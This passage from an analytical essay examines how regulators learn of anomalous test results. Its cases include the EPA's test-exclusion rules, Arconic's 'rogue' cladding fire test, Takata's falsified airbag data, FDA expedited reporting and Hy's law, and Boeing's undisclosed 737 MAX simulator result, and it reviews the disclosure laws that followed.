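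A yes-or-no declaration of whether any tests were excluded probably won't help much with that decision, because most honest makers will have aborted a test or had an instrument fail at some point and will answer yes. The EPA would learn much more, for very little extra work, by asking for the number of excluded tests and a one-line reason for each. Still, even with a yes-or-no question, a company would have to make a false statement to hide a run, when otherwise it could have kept quiet.

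The declaration also covers only the engine that the maker chose for certification. A maker that tried three prototypes and submitted the cleanest would not have to mention the other two in the declaration. The snowmobile rule is not limited to one engine. But both rules require the maker to describe the engines it selected for testing and explain why it chose them, which gives the EPA a starting point for further questions.

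*Applicability and General Provisions* (40 CFR 1065.2), part of the EPA's general test procedures, allows the agency to void a certificate if it finds that a company intentionally submitted false, incomplete or misleading information. This would also apply to a company that ignores data from incomplete tests, or from repeat tests with higher emissions. If a company misled the EPA to get an alternative test procedure approved, the agency may void the certificates of every engine family that the company tested with that procedure.

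According to the same rule, emission data are generally not eligible for confidential treatment, so a maker usually can't claim that a bad result is a trade secret. This only helps outsiders get data that the EPA has received.

### Letting a panel decide

So far the company has always made the first decision about whether a run is valid. The US Army instead uses a panel, called a scoring conference, when it tests the reliability of a vehicle or weapon. Testers write up every incident, and the panel judges each report against written criteria, agreed before the test, that set out what the system has to be able to do and which incidents count against it. A broken transmission would normally count, but an incident that the test itself caused, such as a loose measuring cable jamming a lever, is a "no test" and doesn't count. The panel also assigns a cause, such as hardware, software or the crew.

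These decisions feed directly into the result, because the usual measure of reliability is

mean time between failures = operating hours / number of failures counted

A vehicle with ten incidents in 1,000 hours has a mean time between failures of 100 hours. If the panel attributes four of them to the crew or the test equipment, and the criteria exclude those causes, the figure rises to 167 hours. The panel's attributions therefore determine whether the vehicle meets a requirement of 150 hours.

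The panel typically includes the office that manages the purchase, a representative of the troops who will use the system, and an independent evaluator. For operational tests, conducted under realistic field conditions, federal law bars any company that helped develop or produce the system from taking part in setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation. This excludes the manufacturer, which has the most obvious interest in the result, but the purchasing office may want its programme to succeed nearly as much, so a lot depends on the independent evaluator.

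### Arconic's "rogue result"

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes how Arconic, which made the tower's cladding panels, handled a bad test result more than twelve years before the fire.

The panels, sold as Reynobond 55 PE, had a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet them to a wall or have them folded into shallow boxes called cassettes. In December 2004 a French testing organisation, CSTB, tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panel's results were consistent with Class B, a good rating. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing more than 400 kilowatts of heat. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*, the cassette burned ten times as quickly as the riveted form and gave off seven times as much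 heat.

The test standard had its own rule for stray results. A laboratory tests at least three specimens and classifies the product by their average. If the average fails, it may test two more, drop the highest and lowest of the five results, and use the average of the middle three. Suppose the limit is 100 and the first three specimens score 80, 90 and 160. Their average is 110, which fails. If the next two score 85 and 95, the laboratory drops the 80 and the 160, and the product passes with 90. The rule is fair in that it limits the extra tests and drops a good result along with the bad one. But it excludes the one specimen that burned fiercely, which is questionable in a fire test because the product could burn the same way on somebody's wall.

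Arconic did not use this rule. It ran no further tests on cassettes at the time and did not discuss the result with CSTB. Claude Wehrle of Arconic told the Inquiry that the company had treated the test as a rogue result, mainly because it expected cassettes, which have fewer exposed edges, to do better than riveted panels. CSTB had reported that the results could not be used but gave an idea of how the product would behave in a fire. Wehrle said he took this to mean that the test did not reflect the product's real performance, an interpretation the Inquiry found odd.

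The Inquiry also found that Arconic had no reasonable excuse for not testing again. If the company believed the result was a fluke, it could have run another test to show it. Under the FDA's approach, the result would have stood, because Arconic expected the cassette to do well but had no documented event to explain why it hadn't. No form of the product met Class B in later tests, and the Inquiry concluded that by 2011 Arconic knew very well that the 2004 result was representative.

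The riveted panel's good test result was less reliable than the poor result, but nobody at Arconic had called it rogue. In an internal e-mail in 2016, Wehrle wrote that Arconic had obtained the riveted panel's rating by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish what had been arranged, but thought it more likely than not that the test was unrepresentative of real use.

Arconic went on telling customers that the panel was Class B in either form. In 2006 it applied to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certification body whose approval it needed to sell in Britain. On its application form, the BBA invited applicants to supply any test data they had and said that this might make the certificate cheaper. Arconic did not mention the cassette test. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed how much worse the cassettes performed.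 Building reported that the president of Arconic's French company denied "deliberate concealment" and said that the BBA could have found out about the test in an audit. That may be true, but an auditor would have needed a reason to look for a test that the application left out. With a mandatory question about other tests, like the one for small petrol engines, Arconic would at least have had to admit the result or lie about it.

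### Takata's airbag data

Arconic had a poor excuse for setting its result aside, but employees at Takata, a Japanese supplier of car parts, simply changed the numbers. Takata made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate as a propellant. From about 2000, it knew that some did not meet carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, 2017) states that Takata admitted sending carmakers false reports, some of which omitted the ruptures. It continued to withhold the true data after inflators had begun to injure and kill people on the road.

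The indictment of three Takata executives, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017), alleges that they called removing or altering unfavourable data "XX-ing". It also quotes a June 2005 e-mail in which one of them wrote that they had no choice but to manipulate the data. These are allegations against the individuals, but the company pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties* dates the scheme from 2000 to 2015. The penalty was a $25 million fine and $975 million in restitution, most of it for carmakers. CBS News reported a worldwide toll at the time of at least 16 deaths and more than 180 injuries.

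Rules about invalid runs do little against this kind of fraud, because someone willing to invent a result can also invent an assignable cause. Raw data are harder to fake convincingly. A carmaker with the pressure recordings and the burst inflators might have noticed that the reports didn't match them.

Sources disagree about whether carmakers would have acted on accurate data. The plea agreement states that they would have insisted on a solution or refused the inflators. Safety Research & Strategies (2017), a consultancy, quotes that passage and calls it nonsense.

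## Reporting a single severe event

A company testing a new drug on people can't wait until the final report to disclose a severe injury, because other patients are still taking the drug. US rules therefore require it to report some events within days, even if they happened to only one patient. Deciding which events to report is hard because many patients in trials are seriously ill to begin with, and some would have had a heart attack or gone into hospital without the drug.

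### The trigger in US drug trials

eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (21 CFR 312.32) covers trials under an investigational new drug application, or IND, which a company files with the FDA before it gives an unapproved drug to people. The company must send an expedited report about any event that meets three conditions:

- It is serious. The patient died or was at immediate risk of death, had to go into hospital or stay there longer, suffered a significant disability, or had a child with a birth defect. An event that needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes may also count.
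- It is unexpected. The investigator brochure, in which the company summarises the drug's known risks for the doctors running the trial, doesn't list the event at that severity or in that specific form.
- There is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it.

An event counts as serious if either the company or the trial doctor thinks it is, so the company can't overrule the doctor. The company decides whether there is evidence of a causal link. This makes some sense because the company sees the cases from every hospital, while one doctor may have treated only a few patients.

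Whether an event is unexpected depends on the brochure, which the company writes. A company might be tempted to list every imaginable harm so that no event would be unexpected, but the rule limits this. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected. A harm is also unexpected if the brochure attributes it to similar drugs but not to this one. Even for a serious reaction that the brochure lists, the company must report a clinically important increase in its rate.

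The company must send the report to the FDA and to all the doctors it supplies with the drug within 15 calendar days of deciding that the event qualifies. For an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, it must also notify the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information. If it hears of a non-fatal liver injury on 2 March and takes three weeks to decide that it qualifies, the report is due on 7 April. The rule requires companies to investigate promptly but sets no deadline for the decision.

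Each report must identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them, so the FDA doesn't have to find the pattern by itself. Under the rule, a report is also not an admission that the drug caused the harm. This removes one reason not to report, though a plaintiff's lawyer might still find the report useful.

### One case or many

The rule distinguishes three kinds of evidence that a drug caused an event. One case is enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs in general, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. One or a few cases may be enough if drugs don't usually cause the event but it is rare among the people in the trial, such as a torn tendon. Events that are common in these patients even without the drug count only if the combined cases show that they happen more often with the drug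 than in a control group.

Suppose a company gives a drug to 1,000 people over 65 and a placebo to another 1,000. The company could conclude very little from one heart attack in the drug group. Twelve in the drug group and four in the placebo group would be more worrying. If the drug had no effect, each of the 16 heart attacks would be equally likely to fall in either group, and 12 or more would fall in the drug group about 4% of the time.

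To make this comparison, someone has to know who received the drug, and trials usually keep that secret to avoid bias. The company can instead count heart attacks in both groups together and find out who received the drug only if the total is too high. If it expected eight and sees 16, that is a warning, but a weaker one than comparing the groups would give, because the total has doubled while the rate in the drug group has tripled.

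The FDA announced its latest guidance on these duties in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The guidance changed the recommended methods to reduce the need for unblinding, and added advice for small trials and rare diseases, where there may never be enough cases to compare. It replaced a 2012 version, but the rule's text still dates from 2010.

A further exception covers trials that measure deaths or major illness as their main result. The company normally reports those events as the trial plan prescribes, because separate notices for each death would add little to the final count. However, if a patient dies of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and the evidence suggests the drug caused the reaction, the company must still send an expedited report.

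### Hy's law

An authority can learn a lot about a drug's risk to the liver from one or two patients. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) calls liver damage the most frequent single cause of safety-related drug withdrawals over the previous 50 years. Most of the drugs withdrawn for this reason caused death or a liver transplant in no more than one patient in 10,000. An application typically covers 1,000 to 3,000 patients, and at that rate even 3,000 patients give only a 26% chance of seeing at least one such case.

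The FDA therefore looks for a milder and more common pattern. It calls the rule Hy's law, after the physician Hyman Zimmerman, who noticed that patients with this kind of injury often died. A patient is a Hy's law case if:

1. the blood contains more than three times the upper limit of normal of ALT or AST, two enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells;
2. it also contains more than twice the upper limit of bilirubin, a yellow waste product that the liver clears from the blood, with no sign of blocked bile ducts (the usual check is that another enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, stays below twice its limit);
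3. nothing else explains the results, such as viral hepatitis, alcohol, gallstones, heart failure or another drug.

High ALT or AST should also be more common among all the patients on the drug than in the control group.

Enzymes alone are a poor guide. Tacrine raised them in as many as half of patients but did not cause severe liver injury. Bilirubin adds a lot of information because the liver has far more capacity to clear it than it needs. By the time bilirubin builds up, the damage is so extensive that some patients may not recover. Zimmerman found that between 10% and 50% of patients with this kind of injury died, in the days before transplants. In later studies in Spain and Sweden, about 10% died or needed a transplant, which gives a simple estimate:

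rate of severe liver injury ≈ rate of Hy's law cases / 10

If a drug severely injures one patient in 10,000, about one in 1,000 should be a Hy's law case. A trial of 3,000 patients then has a 95% chance of including at least one Hy's law case and an 80% chance of including at least two. As in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, an uncommon event that a test can detect serves as a proxy for a rarer one that it will probably miss.

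### How well the rule has worked

Trials of dilevalol, a blood-pressure drug, produced two Hy's law cases in about 1,000 patients. The FDA did not approve the drug, and a study in Portugal, where it was already on sale, later found fatal liver injury. Trials of tasosartan, another blood-pressure drug, produced one case. The FDA asked for data on many more patients, and development ended.

Two cases occurred among 1,195 patients taking the painkiller bromfenac, or about one in 600. Dividing that rate by ten gives a prediction of one severe injury in 6,000 patients with long-term use. The FDA approved the drug in July 1997 for short-term use only, with a recommended maximum of ten days. Doctors prescribed it for longer anyway, reports of liver failure arrived within six months, and the drug left the market in June 1998. Later estimates of the rate of liver failure were around one in 10,000.

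The prediction was close, but partly by luck. Two cases in 1,195 patients are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from one in 4,900 to one in 165, so the predicted rate of severe injury ranges from about one in 49,000 to one in 1,700. Hy's law is much more reliable for identifying a dangerous drug than for estimating how dangerous it is. The company had also disclosed both cases, and the FDA had understood them, but the attempt to limit how doctors used the drug failed.

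According to the FDA, no drug with Hy's law cases has later turned out to be safe for the liver in a larger population. But a false alarm would be hard to discover. Tasosartan, for example, never reached a large population after its one Hy's law case, so nobody knows whether it would have harmed anyone.

The rule is more useful for predicting a drug's effect on a population than on an individual patient. *Biomarkers in DILI*, a review of laboratory signs of liver injury, notes that most patients who meet the criteria recover fully. It also questions the alkaline phosphatase limit, because high levels of the enzyme don't seem to protect patients from liver failure. A company that applies the limit strictly could therefore leave out some dangerous cases.

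The criteria may also mean something different in patients who already have liver disease or an inherited condition that raises bilirubin. And they can miss a drug that kills without producing the expected pattern of liver injury. Fialuridine caused only modest liver injury at first, then destroyed the cells' ability to use oxygen, and several organs failed over a period of months.

A trial without any Hy's law cases limits the estimated risk of severe liver injury but doesn't rule it out. By the 3/n rule, if there are no cases among 3,000 patients, the upper limit is one in 1,000 for Hy's law cases and therefore one in 10,000 for severe injury. If five million people took the drug, 500 of them could still die or need a transplant. This calculation is also valid only if doctors tested the patients' blood often enough to detect Hy's law cases. If they stop the drug as soon as liver enzymes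 rise, as they sometimes should, they protect the patient but may never find out whether bilirubin would have risen too.

The FDA wants the company to report a possible case before ruling out other causes. Doctors should repeat the blood tests within 48 to 72 hours, because enzyme levels can rise and fall quickly, and a late repeat can make a real warning look like a laboratory error. Some early reports will turn out to be hepatitis, and the company can correct them later. But with two laboratory values on record, it would find it hard to argue that there is nothing to report. If the company applies for approval, it must list the possible cases again, with a narrative of each.

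### Aviation and nuclear power

Aircraft makers and nuclear suppliers must also report certain failures quickly. The aviation rule is 14 CFR 21.3, which ARSA (2023) reproduces in its training material. The nuclear rule is 10 CFR Part 21, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR), and the table shows its text as of June 2026.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A failure or defect that has caused one of a list of events, such as a fire or an engine failure, or a defect in a delivered product that could cause one | 24 hours after the company determines that it has occurred | FAA |
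| Nuclear power | A defect in a safety-related part, or a breach of the rules, that could create a substantial safety hazard | Two days after a director or responsible officer learns of it; written report within 30 days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |

Both rules can apply before anyone has been hurt. The nuclear rule applies if a defect could create a substantial safety hazard, which is a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public.

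Companies have more time to report than the deadlines suggest. In aviation, the 24 hours begin only when the company decides that a reportable failure has occurred. A nuclear supplier has 60 days to evaluate a departure from the technical requirements, then five working days to inform a director, who has another two days to notify the NRC, for a total of almost ten weeks. The 60 days start when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem, so slow paperwork delays every later step. If the evaluation isn't finished after 60 days, the company must at least send an interim report.

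The aviation rule also has a large exception, as ARSA shows: a company need not report a failure that it determines came from improper maintenance or use. That explanation may often be right, but the company decides, and the FAA may never hear of the failure. The nuclear rule handles this risk better because companies must keep their evaluations of all deviations for five years, including those they judged harmless, and let the NRC inspect them. A director who knowingly fails to report a defect faces a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes.

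Neither rule would have covered run 6, but the drug rule applies during the test phase. It also covers laboratory and animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people, which are probably the nearest medical equivalent of run 6.

The nuclear rule may change soon. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations by 23 November 2026, and Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the agency expected to meet that deadline.

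### Too many reports

The main objection to these duties is that they flood the authority with reports nobody can use. The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) describes what FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin found when they examined a random sample of 160 reports from 2015.

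Of the 160 reports, 86% were uninformative or did not meet the FDA's criteria. More than half (54%) concerned events that the company's documents already listed as risks. Only 38 reports met all three conditions, and 16 of those described events that doctors would expect in such patients with or without the drug. The remaining 22, or 14% of the total, were useful. In a sample of this size, the true share could be about 9% to 20%, but even at 20% the office would have to read four reports that were not useful for every one that was.

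Pointless reports burden doctors as well as the FDA. Every participating doctor receives them, and one who has read 50 may not read the next report very carefully. Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* quotes Jarow's complaint that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often.

The 2010 rule was supposed to prevent this. According to CTTI (2021), a body that works to improve clinical trials, the rule aimed to set a higher threshold for companies and eliminate uninformative reports of individual cases. It required evidence that the drug had caused the event, gave the company the final decision on causation, and moved common events into the aggregate analysis. The FDA expected full compliance by September 2011.

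Mezher reports that Jarow and his colleagues found a slight increase in the number of reports companies sent to the cancer office. A raw count can't separate the effect of the rule from growth in cancer research, but the 2015 sample shows that companies were still sending a great many reports that the rule didn't require. Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017), in *Sponsors’ and investigative staffs' perceptions of the current investigational new drug safety*, also say that most reports remained uninformative, even after CTTI issued recommendations in 2013. This is hardly independent confirmation, since Jarow co-wrote the paper, which relied partly on an FDA audit.

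Jarow and his colleagues blame differences between countries' rules, fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for aggregate reporting. The first problem persists. In *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, a 2026 interview study, trial staff in Britain described inconsistencies between sponsors and between regulatory authorities. Liability is probably the hardest to fix, because a company loses almost nothing by sending a needless report but could pay heavily for withholding one that mattered. Tighter wording does little to change that. Anyone can check whether the brochure lists an event, yet more than half of the sampled reports failed that condition.

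A trigger can also be too narrow. Suppose the FDA had asked for reports of liver injury only when the excess over the control group was statistically significant. Two cases among 1,000 patients on a drug and none among 1,000 on a placebo would not qualify, because both cases would fall in the drug group by chance a quarter of the time. The FDA would have had no early warning from a result like dilevalol's. A trigger that required liver failure would be even worse, because most trials of a dangerous drug would not set it off.

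Companies must also list all adverse events in an annual report, so the FDA should still learn of an event that falls outside the trigger. But it could learn of it up to a year late, after many more patients have taken the drug.

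## What aircraft makers must tell the regulator

A bad test result on an aircraft still in development has to reach the FAA through the certification process, because aviation's 24-hour reporting rule does not cover it. The result can get lost at almost any step of that process.

### Where a result can get lost

| Step | What the FAA receives | How an anomalous result can get lost |
|---|---|---|
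| Certification plan | A list of the tests and analyses that will show compliance with each rule | The plan contains no test that would produce the result again |
| Development tests, including simulator sessions | Nothing automatically | Engineers treat the result as part of their design work and file it internally |
| Conformity check | Evidence that the test aircraft matches the design | The result came from an earlier version, so nobody thinks it still matters |
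| Applicant's flight test report | The results of the applicant's own flight tests | The test took place in a simulator, or the report only summarises it |
| Official flight tests | Whatever FAA pilots observe for themselves | The flights do not include the failure |
| Finding of compliance | A signature | The person who signs knows of the result but does not pass it on |

The requirement in 14 CFR 21.35 that applicants submit a flight test report is the closest this process comes to a general duty to disclose test results. But the rule doesn't require raw recordings or a register of all flights, and it doesn't cover simulators. Some failures are too dangerous to try in the air, so companies test them only in a simulator, and those are often the failures an authority would most want to know about.

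### Company employees who act for the FAA

The signature in the last row may come from an employee of the applicant. The FAA allows large manufacturers to appoint authorised representatives, who check designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while the company still pays and supervises them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked at Boeing. Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is harsh, but it draws heavily on internal documents from Boeing and the FAA.

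Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. A 2019 review that the FAA commissioned from several aviation authorities found 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw them, or about one for every 60. With so few engineers, the FAA could hardly have done the work itself. For the 737 MAX, it initially let Boeing's representatives accept about 40% of the certification plans and later handed over more.

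Under an older system, individual representatives had regular contact with someone at the FAA. The newer system put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA, partly to keep the FAA's experts from getting too many inquiries. The 2019 review found that this prevented representatives from raising concerns freely. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

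Representatives also had no specific duty to report concerns to the FAA. Their job was to decide whether a design met the rules, so a worrying result that broke no rule might never reach the FAA.

### Ten seconds in a simulator

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they made the aircraft less stable. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single false reading could activate it.

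This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

Boeing had tested a similar failure in a simulator in 2012. In an e-mail of 1 November that year, an engineer described how two test pilots had coped when the stabiliser moved by itself during a tightening turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the switch that cuts power to the stabiliser, and found the condition "catastrophic". On the FAA's severity scale, a catastrophic failure is one that would probably kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft.

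The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, because some pilots would not react quickly, or one level lower, as hazardous, on the assumption that trained pilots would. Boeing chose the lower rating. Between 2015 and 2018, it issued six versions of an internal document on MCAS, each stating that pilots typically took about four seconds to react and that taking more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. Boeing issued the last version more than a year after the FAA had certified the aircraft.

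At least four authorised representatives wrote, reviewed, approved or received these documents. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing found no record of having shared the documents, and no rule required it to do so.

Boeing's own chief engineer for the 737 MAX, Michael Teal, said he first heard of the result in 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff. He had approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016 without knowing about the slow reaction or that the software relied on a single sensor.

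During a flight on 13 June 2016, a Boeing test pilot noticed that MCAS was working against him as he tried to adjust the stabiliser. An authorised representative raised concerns, and an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Nine days later, participants in a meeting concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and that a small adjustment would be enough, without further flight tests. The FAA never learned of the representative's concerns.

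### Was the result decisive?

Boeing could point out that only one of the two pilots reacted slowly, and that the other had matched the FAA's guidance. That guidance assumes pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and deal with it within four seconds. Boeing assumed that an MCAS failure would look and feel like a runaway stabiliser, so pilots would follow a procedure they already knew.

When the committee's staff asked Teal about the test, he said he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The committee's chairman asked Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, whether the agency had known of the ten-second reaction. Dickson said the FAA knew an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabiliser, which pilots were trained to handle.

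The committee replied that both answers overlooked what the test had shown, which was that one of Boeing's own test pilots, presumably better prepared than most, failed to react in time. Everyone already knew what would happen if pilots failed to react.

The committee is right about this, but two pilots are far too few to estimate how often it would happen. If only one crew in 40 were that slow, two trials would still have a 5% chance of including at least one slow reaction, so the result is compatible with any share of slow crews from about 2.5% upwards.

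But even 2.5% would have been a serious problem. If the aim is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and one crew in 40 reacts too slowly, false sensor readings that set off MCAS must occur less than once in 25 million hours:

1 in 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1 in 40 = 1 in 25,000,000

This calculation is rough, because a slow reaction might be survivable in some conditions. But a single sensor on the outside of an aircraft, where birds and airport equipment can hit it, is very unlikely to be that reliable. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment, though many of these would not have activated MCAS.

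The evidence for the four-second assumption was no better than the evidence against it. The 2019 review found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance, and noted that pilots in accidents may take much longer to recognise a failure. Boeing treated the fast pilot as typical and the slow one as an exception, but two trials were too few to show which was typical. Boeing could have tested more pilots, just as Arconic could have fire-tested more cassettes.

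### What disclosure could have changed

If Boeing had reported the slow reaction before certification, the FAA could have questioned the severity rating and asked for more simulator tests with ordinary airline pilots. The committee quotes FAA guidance, written for small aircraft, that the failure of a single component should never lead to a catastrophic outcome. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor would have been hard to defend. The FAA might also have insisted on training pilots for an MCAS failure.

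Boeing had a strong reason to avoid a simulator training requirement for pilots moving to the 737 MAX from the previous model. If the FAA required that training, Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines obliged it to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million. With 200 firm orders, this would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

The result could have been even more useful after the first crash. On 7 November 2018, four months before the second crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing crews to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the aircraft showed certain symptoms, but did not mention MCAS. The FAA was relying on pilots to react quickly, and Boeing had a record of a test pilot who had reacted slowly.

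However, the FAA could not have learned about many of MCAS's risks from the 2012 result. Boeing ran the test more than three years before it made MCAS more powerful at low speed. According to the US accident investigation board, Boeing's simulator tests also left out the alarms that a false sensor reading would set off in the cockpit, and several alarms at once can slow pilots down. The result also didn't show that MCAS could activate repeatedly, as it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations without a response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move.

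The FAA also might well not have acted. Its top safety official, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that what the agency learned after the first crash, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, had not raised serious red flags for him. He said the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene. A regulator that shares the applicant's assumption may not see a problem in a result that contradicts that assumption.

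The FAA also failed to share information internally. Its test pilots knew about the more powerful version of MCAS because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the group responsible for pilot training. That group agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the crew manual without knowing that the software had changed.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed what had happened and found no breach of the rules, although the FAA never finalised its draft. The committee concluded that the rules were inadequate, since an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice. It called for a duty to disclose this kind of result.

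### The duty since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 105 of the Act, now 49 USC 44704(e) in the U.S. Code, tells the FAA to require makers of large aircraft, mainly airliners and bigger business jets, to submit "safety critical information". This has to include:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can control the aircraft or change its path or speed without a command from the crew
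- the same information about the autopilot and the automatic throttle
- any failure or operating condition that the company "anticipates or has concluded" would have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- a safety assessment of the automatic systems above, and of any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

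The company must also report new information that would materially alter what it has submitted. The duty applies even where the FAA has delegated the review to company employees, so a representative's failure to report the information no longer excuses the company from reporting it.

Under this law, Boeing would clearly have had to describe MCAS and report uncommanded activation as a dangerous failure, because its own documents rated it hazardous even with a quick reaction. It is less clear whether Boeing would have had to report the ten-second reaction. The statute does not mention raw data, test runs or anomalous results. A company could report the failure and its rating, say that pilots typically respond in four seconds, and argue that it had complied. The FAA could reply that the company had "concluded" in writing that a slow reaction would be catastrophic. I think this dispute would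 depend on the meaning of "condition", and a court could decide it either way.

Whether a company must report also depends on what it believes. If its engineers have explained away a strange result, like the one from June 2016, the company has reached no conclusion that it would have to report. US drug trials have a partial safeguard against this, since the trial doctor can classify an event as serious even if the company disagrees.

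The statute would not cover the emergency battery from the earlier example, because that battery is for a small aircraft. An airliner's maker would have to report that an early battery failure could be catastrophic, if it thought so. But the statute would not expressly require it to add that one of nine valid batteries had failed after 12 minutes. The FAA could close this gap without a new law, because the statute lets it decide the form, manner and timing of what companies submit, and it can require any test it considers necessary for safety.

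### Penalties and later changes

A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure duty faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew of the information without disclosing it. A single penalty would be small compared with the $200 million at stake in the Southwest contract. The FAA's power to refuse or revoke a certificate is a much greater threat, but the agency may be reluctant to use it against a manufacturer that many airlines depend on.

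The rules for individuals are narrower. If someone acting for the company knowingly makes a false statement about the required information, the FAA can impose a civil penalty and must revoke any airline transport pilot's certificate they hold. Revocation would end a test pilot's career but would not affect an engineer who has never held the certificate. Because these penalties are for false statements, they would not apply to an employee who said nothing.

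The Act also covers changes that a company plays down. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. The Act required the FAA to revise its procedures so that anyone seeking to amend a large aircraft's certificate must list all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start. For new large aircraft, the FAA must also assemble a team with experts in flight controls, software and human behaviour, which should make information less likely to stay within one office.

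Congress amended the same section of the U.S. Code in 2024 but left the disclosure duty unchanged. Applicants must now certify that the design data they submit show compliance, or that other factors provide an equivalent level of safety. This requirement makes a false claim riskier, but a company can honestly make the certification and still leave out a result it considers irrelevant.

A less noticed but possibly more important part of the 2024 law told the FAA to consider accepting data from high-fidelity engineering laboratories as evidence of compliance, with or instead of data from a flying aircraft, as part of changes due by May 2026. This could spare test pilots some dangerous flights and produce far more data. But a company that can use good simulator results to win approval should also have to hand over the bad ones. Otherwise it could repeat a simulator test until it got the result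 it wanted, at much less cost than with a real aircraft.

### Keeping safety reports confidential

Telling the FAA is not the same as telling the public. Under 49 USC 44735, another section of the U.S. Code, the FAA may not release certain safety information in response to a freedom-of-information request. The protected material includes:

- employees' reports of safety problems under the Aviation Safety Action Program
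- data that airlines collect from routine flights
- records from observers who watch crews at work
- data from safety management systems, which companies use to find and control risks
- analyses based on any of these

The protection originally covered only information that companies submitted voluntarily and that no other law required. In 2024, Congress extended it to the listed kinds of data when a company submits them for a safety management system, even if a regulation requires that system. Other federal agencies that receive protected data from the FAA must keep them confidential. The FAA may still release information after removing everything likely to identify the people or companies that submitted it, and accident investigators keep their usual powers.

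The argument for confidentiality is that the FAA can't demand a report of something it doesn't know about. A pilot who misread an instrument and landed safely may be the only person who knows, and has little reason to report the mistake if it could end up in a newspaper. Suppose 100 such mistakes happen in a year, and pilots would report 20 of them if reports were published but 80 if they were confidential. The FAA would learn much more from the confidential system, and could still publish the general pattern without names.

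The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count unreported mistakes, and an increase in reports could also mean that more was going wrong. Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether the FAA did anything about the reports it received. It is reasonable to want to check, given how the agency responded to the first 737 MAX crash.

The case for using confidentiality to encourage disclosure is weaker for certification tests than for a pilot's mistake. A company already has to keep records of its tests, and the authority can require it to hand them over, so it doesn't need the same encouragement as an individual who could easily stay silent. The confidentiality rule partly reflects this difference, because information that a company must submit isn't protected just because the company calls it voluntary. Certification data may still be exempt from release for other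 reasons, such as trade secrecy.

Fear of publicity is only one reason employees don't report safety concerns. Keeping a report out of the newspapers doesn't help an employee who fears a manager or expects the report to be ignored. In an FAA survey of its aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why employees don't report them. Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the figures may not represent everyone.

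## Access to full clinical trial data

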